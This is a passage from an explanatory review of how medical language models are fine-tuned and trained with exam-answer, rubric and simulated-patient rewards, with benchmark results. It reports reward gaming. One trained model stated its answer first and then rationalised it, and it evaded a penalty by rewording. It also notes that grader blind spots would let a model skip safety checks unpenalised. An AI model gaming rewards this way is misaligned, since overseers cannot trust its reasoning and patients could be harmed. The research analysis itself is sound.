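*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) supports using general data similar to what the model was originally trained on, though its evidence comes from outside medicine. Llama-3-70B-Instruct averaged 39.00 on general tests before tuning and 39.21 after training that included instructions reconstructed to resemble its original training instructions. When a public instruction dataset was used instead, the average fell by more than 3 points.

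Another remedy, from *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), gives less weight in the loss to tokens where the model confidently predicts a different token, since forcing those changes does the most damage. Ordinary medical tuning lowered the average on three general tests, including IFEval, from 86.1 to 81.3. With this method, the average fell only to 84.5, and the medical score was slightly higher than with ordinary tuning. However, a model confident in an outdated treatment may be slower to learn the new one.

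Model merging combines two trained models that have the same structure. The simplest method takes a weighted average, wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂, of the corresponding parameters in the medical and general models. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) merges GatorTronLlama, a clinical model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The merged models kept much of the ability to follow instructions while doing well on tasks such as summarising radiology reports. This is encouraging for hospital work, but the paper doesn't test merging on a model tuned with exam questions.

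Changing the model less is simpler, but it can limit what the model learns. *InstructReplay* includes a test of LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA reduced the average loss on general tests from 28.1 points to 13.7, but it also reduced the gain on new questions from 15.2 points to 5.1. A low learning rate doesn't guarantee protection either. Gemma-3-27B was trained at a tenth of Apertus-70B's learning rate and still lost 20 points on IFEval.

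Developers can also add preference training after the medical tuning. It uses pairs of responses to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Med42-v2 had this training, but its published MedQA score doesn't show whether it repaired any damage. If the judges who pick the preferred responses favour longer answers, as some of the MeditronFO judges did, preference training could restore instruction following but make the answers even longer.

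## What happens when exam answers are used as rewards?

Developers can also train a model on exam questions without giving it a target response, using reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. The model writes its own reasoning and chooses an option, a program compares the option with the answer key, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. Rejection sampling also uses the key, but it trains the model on a teacher's successful answers and discards the failures. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts and also makes the failures less likely.

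Using exam answers as rewards can raise a model's multiple-choice scores a lot. Whether it improves the model's reasoning is much less clear, since the reward depends only on the final answer.

### One question, eight attempts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the question about the pregnant woman with a bladder infection. Three attempts end in the answer marked correct, nitrofurantoin, and receive a reward of 1. The other five receive 0.

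Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, trained their AlphaMed models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same question. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r).

Here the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375/0.484 ≈ −0.77. Training then increases

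J = (1/8) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢ,ₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ,ₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ),

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and ρᵢ,ₜ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Tokens in the three correct attempts become more likely and tokens in the other five less likely. The clip function removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a share ε in one update.

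Every token in an attempt has the same advantage. As with rejection sampling, training therefore reinforces any false statements in an attempt that reaches the correct answer as strongly as the true ones.

### Questions without a signal, and wrong keys

If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. For a model that gets a question right with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both right and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% for p = 50% but 34% for p = 95%.

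Many exam questions are of little use for this kind of training because the model gets them right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. Before training, Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct try each of MedQA's 10,178 training questions five times. It got 1,970 right every time and 4,393 wrong every time, which together make up 63% of the questions.

A wrong answer key has no effect if the model never chooses the option marked correct, because all the rewards are then zero. It does more harm when the model occasionally chooses that option. Suppose the key marked doxycycline, which can harm a fetus, as correct, and the model chose nitrofurantoin seven times and doxycycline once. The doxycycline attempt would get an advantage of +2.65, and each of the seven attempts that were actually correct would get −0.38.

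*Baichuan-M2* (Baichuan-M2 Team, 2025) describes two choices that should limit this damage. The team left out the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives rare successes extra weight. Without that step, the doxycycline attempt's advantage would be 1.4 times that of a correct attempt in the three-out-of-eight example, instead of twice. The team also kept only questions on which strong language models reached the keyed answer.

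### HuatuoGPT-o1

In an early medical example, *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (December 2024) turned exam questions into open-ended ones to stop the model from guessing among the options. They started with 192,000 training questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, then dropped those that were short, that three small models all answered correctly, or that had no single clear answer. GPT-4o rewrote the remaining 40,000 or so without options.

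A free-text answer is harder to check than a multiple-choice letter, because many diseases and drugs have several names. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the key and determine the reward. In a hand-checked sample from the reward stage, GPT-4o graded 94.5% of answers correctly, compared with 74.5% for a program that looked for the exact wording.

The team first fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models on GPT-4o's reasoning for half of the questions, including passages in which GPT-4o revised a wrong answer. They then trained the models on the other half with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one, and 0 if the model didn't reason before answering. For this stage they used PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing a group of attempts.

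The 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven multiple-choice tests rose from 55.4% to 59.8% after the first stage and 63.9% after the second. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose from 70.3% to 71.0% and then to 73.4%. The second stage also introduced 20,000 new questions, so some of its gain may come from the extra data.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on the original questions with only the correct option as the target. Its MedQA score rose from 58.7% to 60.0%, but its score on medical questions from MMLU-Pro fell from 58.2% to 54.3%. This supports the argument that a model learns little from answer letters alone.

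Rewards helped more when the model had already learned to reason at length. They added 1.1 points on average for a model that wrote about 80 tokens per answer, and 3.6 points for one that wrote about 700. A longer answer gives training more steps to reinforce, though the extra steps may be wrong.

None of these tests involved real patients. HuatuoGPT-o1 did much worse than the models it was trained from on ClinBench-HPB's cases from websites and hospitals, though its exam training may not be the main cause.

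### Rewards without a teacher's reasoning

HuatuoGPT-o1 learned its style of reasoning from GPT-4o before it earned any rewards. Two projects from 2025 left out that step.

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small pretrained model without instruction tuning. The model was trained on MedQA's training questions with a reward of 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The trained model did about as well on MedQA as a copy fine-tuned on the answers, and about 8 points better on 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro.

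With 818 questions, an 8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the fine-tuned copy had learned to answer without reasoning, so the gap may come from reasoning during the test rather than from the rewards. A copy fine-tuned on a teacher's reasoning would have been a fairer comparison.

AlphaMed can be roughly compared with HuatuoGPT-o1 in that way because both were trained from the same starting models. Liu and colleagues trained AlphaMed on about 19,000 questions, roughly half from MedQA and half from MedMCQA. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 questions, which covered each question about once. The table shows their reported scores.

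| Test | Llama-3.1-8B → AlphaMed | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B → AlphaMed | HuatuoGPT-o1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7% → 76.2% | 72.6% | 78.4% → 87.5% | 83.3% |
| MedMCQA | 56.2% → 64.5% | 60.4% | 72.5% → 75.1% | 73.6% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% → 80.4% | 79.2% | 78.5% → 80.9% | 80.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 58.7% → 66.7% | 63.7% | 74.5% → 79.6% | 76.1% |
| GPQA, medical | 42.7% → 58.4% | 55.4% | 55.7% → 77.5% | 66.7% |
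| MedXpertQA | 13.0% → 22.1% | 16.8% | 21.3% → 32.6% | 26.4% |

AlphaMed was trained on only the first two datasets, so its gains on the other four tests show that it learned more than patterns specific to those two exams. Gains of this size also seem possible without a teacher's reasoning. But all six tests are multiple-choice, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test open-ended questions.

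Some of the improvement may come from reasoning step by step, which the Llama models were apparently not asked to do. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason this way was alone enough to raise its GPQA score by 10 points, but it added only 3 points on MedQA and 1 on MedXpertQA. Step-by-step reasoning could therefore explain much of the smaller AlphaMed's gain on GPQA, but probably not its gains on the other two tests.

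Answer format may matter too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 41% of the time on average in five attempts at each MedQA training question, compared with 58.7% on the test questions. The attempts at the training questions had to put the answer in a special box, and a missing box may have counted as an error. If so, the rewards also taught the model to use the box.

The model improved even without hard questions. Liu and colleagues trained one version only on questions that the starting model had answered correctly in all five attempts, and it still beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B on MedXpertQA. Such questions can contain few facts that were new to the model, so the rewards probably improved its use of facts it had already learned. Training only on the hardest questions helped on MedXpertQA but gave worse results on the other tests. Wrong answer keys may be part of the reason, because they are likely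 to be more common among questions that a model never gets right.

Doubling the training questions from 1,200 to 2,400 raised the average score on the six tests by 0.9 points with MedQA and 1.4 with MedMCQA, but had no effect with PubMedQA's artificial questions. Liu and colleagues suggest the results differed because longer questions are more informative, but that is hard to establish from three datasets. Another possible explanation is that nearly all the artificial labels are "yes", so a model can often be rewarded for answering "yes" without reading the abstract.

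Warner and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in 2026 on a mix of exam questions and other checkable tasks. A third of the examples came from MedMCQA, a third were medical calculations and a third were written cases to diagnose. For most calculations, the model earned a reward if its answer was within 5% of the correct value. A language model checked the diagnoses. The run shows that one training program can combine these rewards, but it is weak evidence about their value. The team tested the model only on the same three kinds of task, with 300 questions each for two of them and 100 for the third, where the score has a margin of error of up to 10 points either way.

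### Sounder reasoning or only better answers?

Partway through training, Zhang and colleagues' model began to open its reasoning with a statement such as "The correct answer is C" and justify the choice afterwards. Reasoning written after the answer can't have helped the model find it. When the team penalised this behaviour, the model used other wordings to give the answer early. The team also saw no sign of the model checking its own work, a behaviour researchers have observed after similar training in mathematics.

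These observations come from one small model, though the team saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter one. The AlphaMed and HuatuoGPT-o1 teams measured their gains by final answers, which may not reflect the quality of the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues found that distillation made answers more accurate but reasoning less factual. To test this directly, physicians could grade the individual steps of a model's reasoning before and after reward training.

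Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *MedPRMBench* whether language models could grade reasoning. They took sound reasoning for 6,500 medical questions and made a second version of each with deliberate errors, which physicians reviewed. In one example, the flawed version includes an invented blood test result and uses it in later steps, but still reaches the correct diagnosis of an ovarian tumour. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for both versions.

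Graders had to label each step as right or wrong. The main score averages two F1 values, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising right ones, so a grader can't do well by rejecting everything. GPT-5.4 scored highest among the models that received only instructions, at 75.4%. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reached 86.6% after training on similar examples.

The trained grader found 97.5% of the steps with wrong numbers but only 68.8% of those with a missed safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite, such as a test that should come before a treatment. If developers used this grader to assign rewards, a model could often skip safety checks and prerequisites without losing reward. The errors were also inserted deliberately, and those that models make on their own may be harder to detect.

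Better grading of reasoning steps did little to raise exam scores. Zheng and colleagues had three models answer each MedQA and MedMCQA question 64 times, then chose the final answer by vote. Weighting the votes by the grade of their reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Choosing the answer with the best-graded reasoning did worse than an ordinary vote in five of six comparisons. Exam scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a model's reasoning has improved.

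Graders may be more reliable if they look up evidence. *Med-TIV*, described in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), searches for medical evidence while it checks an argument, and outperformed earlier graders on four sets of medical questions. Searching should help graders most in catching false statements, since it is less likely to reveal a missing step.

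### Rewards from rubrics

GRPO works with any numerical reward, so developers can also reward free-text answers. The Baichuan-M2 Team trained their 32-billion-parameter model in three stages of reinforcement learning. The first used questions with checkable answers, including medical questions. In the second, a language model graded free-text answers against a rubric, and in the third it graded replies to simulated patients.

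Physicians helped write the first rubrics, in which each criterion had a weight from −10 to 10. The team then trained a model to write more rubrics. On 100 cases, the model's criteria agreed with the experts' choices 92.7% of the time. The comparison was lenient because two criteria counted as a match if they covered the same aspect of an answer.

Rubric rewards encouraged the model to try to cover everything in its answers. To counter this, the Baichuan-M2 Team added a bonus of 4/√(length in tokens). The bonus is 0.2 for a 400-token answer and 0.1 for a 1,600-token one, compared with a rubric score that runs from 0 to 1. It applied only when about four-fifths of the attempts at a question were good enough, and the worst fifth never received it. Answers became shorter while HealthBench scores kept rising.

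Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7% on the hardest part of HealthBench, where GPT-5 was the only other model above 32% at the time. But HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so rubric training prepares a model for it much as training on exam questions prepares it for MedQA. Clinicians' judgements or patient outcomes would be more convincing evidence.

Baichuan-M3 is trained with a separate reward for each of four stages of a consultation: asking questions, listing possible diagnoses, ordering tests and making a diagnosis. In Warner and colleagues' tests, Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than Qwen3-235B, a related general-purpose model, on tasks with checkable answers, but higher on open-ended ones.

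One would expect this if training mostly improves the behaviour that earns the reward. But the comparison doesn't establish that, because the two models differ in more than their rewards. The difference on checkable tasks is also tiny, and the language models that judged the open-ended answers may have given higher scores just for the style that rubrics encourage. A controlled test would train two copies of one model on the same cases for equally long, rewarding one for matching the answer key and the other for meeting a rubric.

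The extra training may also have made Baichuan-M3 worse at using tools such as calculators, an ability that neither set of tasks measured. When Warner and colleagues gave it a calculator, it got 77 medical calculations wrong that it had got right without one. In 96% of these cases, it never used the calculator. They suspect that it lost the ability to use such tools during its medical training.

### Rewards from simulated patients

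*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for whole consultations. The model, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, talked to simulated patients in about 57,000 cases and then submitted a diagnosis, a treatment plan and notes. In one case, a woman with swollen lips mentions only "a blood pressure pill" unless the model asks for its name. She started the drug, lisinopril, two weeks ago, and it can cause this kind of swelling.

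A second Gemini model graded each consultation. If every score runs from 0 to 1, the reward is

R = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 each for history-taking, communication, notes and style) − penalties.

A consultation that scores 1 for diagnosis, 0.75 for management and 0.5 for everything else earns about 2.1 points. The model loses 2 points for inventing clinical information, nearly all of that reward. It also loses points for conversations of more than 30 turns, because without this penalty it worked through long lists of symptoms instead of asking about the likely causes.

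Liévin and colleagues tested the model before and after this training on CRAFT-MD, the test that turns exam cases into conversations:

| Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written case, with answer options | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Written case, without options | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| Conversation, with options | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Conversation, without options | 58.1% | 62.8% |

The score in the usual exam format barely changed, while the largest gain came in conversations without answer options. The team reports that none of these differences was statistically significant. The starting model had little room to improve in the exam format, since most CRAFT-MD cases come from MedQA, where faulty questions limit the possible score. On AgentClinic, another test with simulated patients, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on cases based on MedQA and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases based on hospital records,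 but chance could explain either gain.

Clinicians saw a much clearer difference when they compared 97 pairs of simulated consultations without knowing which model was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of pairs and preferred its information gathering in 90.7%. They rated the two models equal on factual accuracy in 77.3%, so the main improvement seems to be in asking questions rather than in medical knowledge.

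The model still made serious mistakes with difficult simulated patients, missing warning signs in 31.5% of these cases, down from 45.5% before training. The grader that supplied the rewards also scored these cases, so the improvement may be overstated. Liévin and colleagues compared the model with its starting model but not with a copy rewarded for exam answers, so the results don't show how much better simulated patients are than exam questions as a source of rewards.
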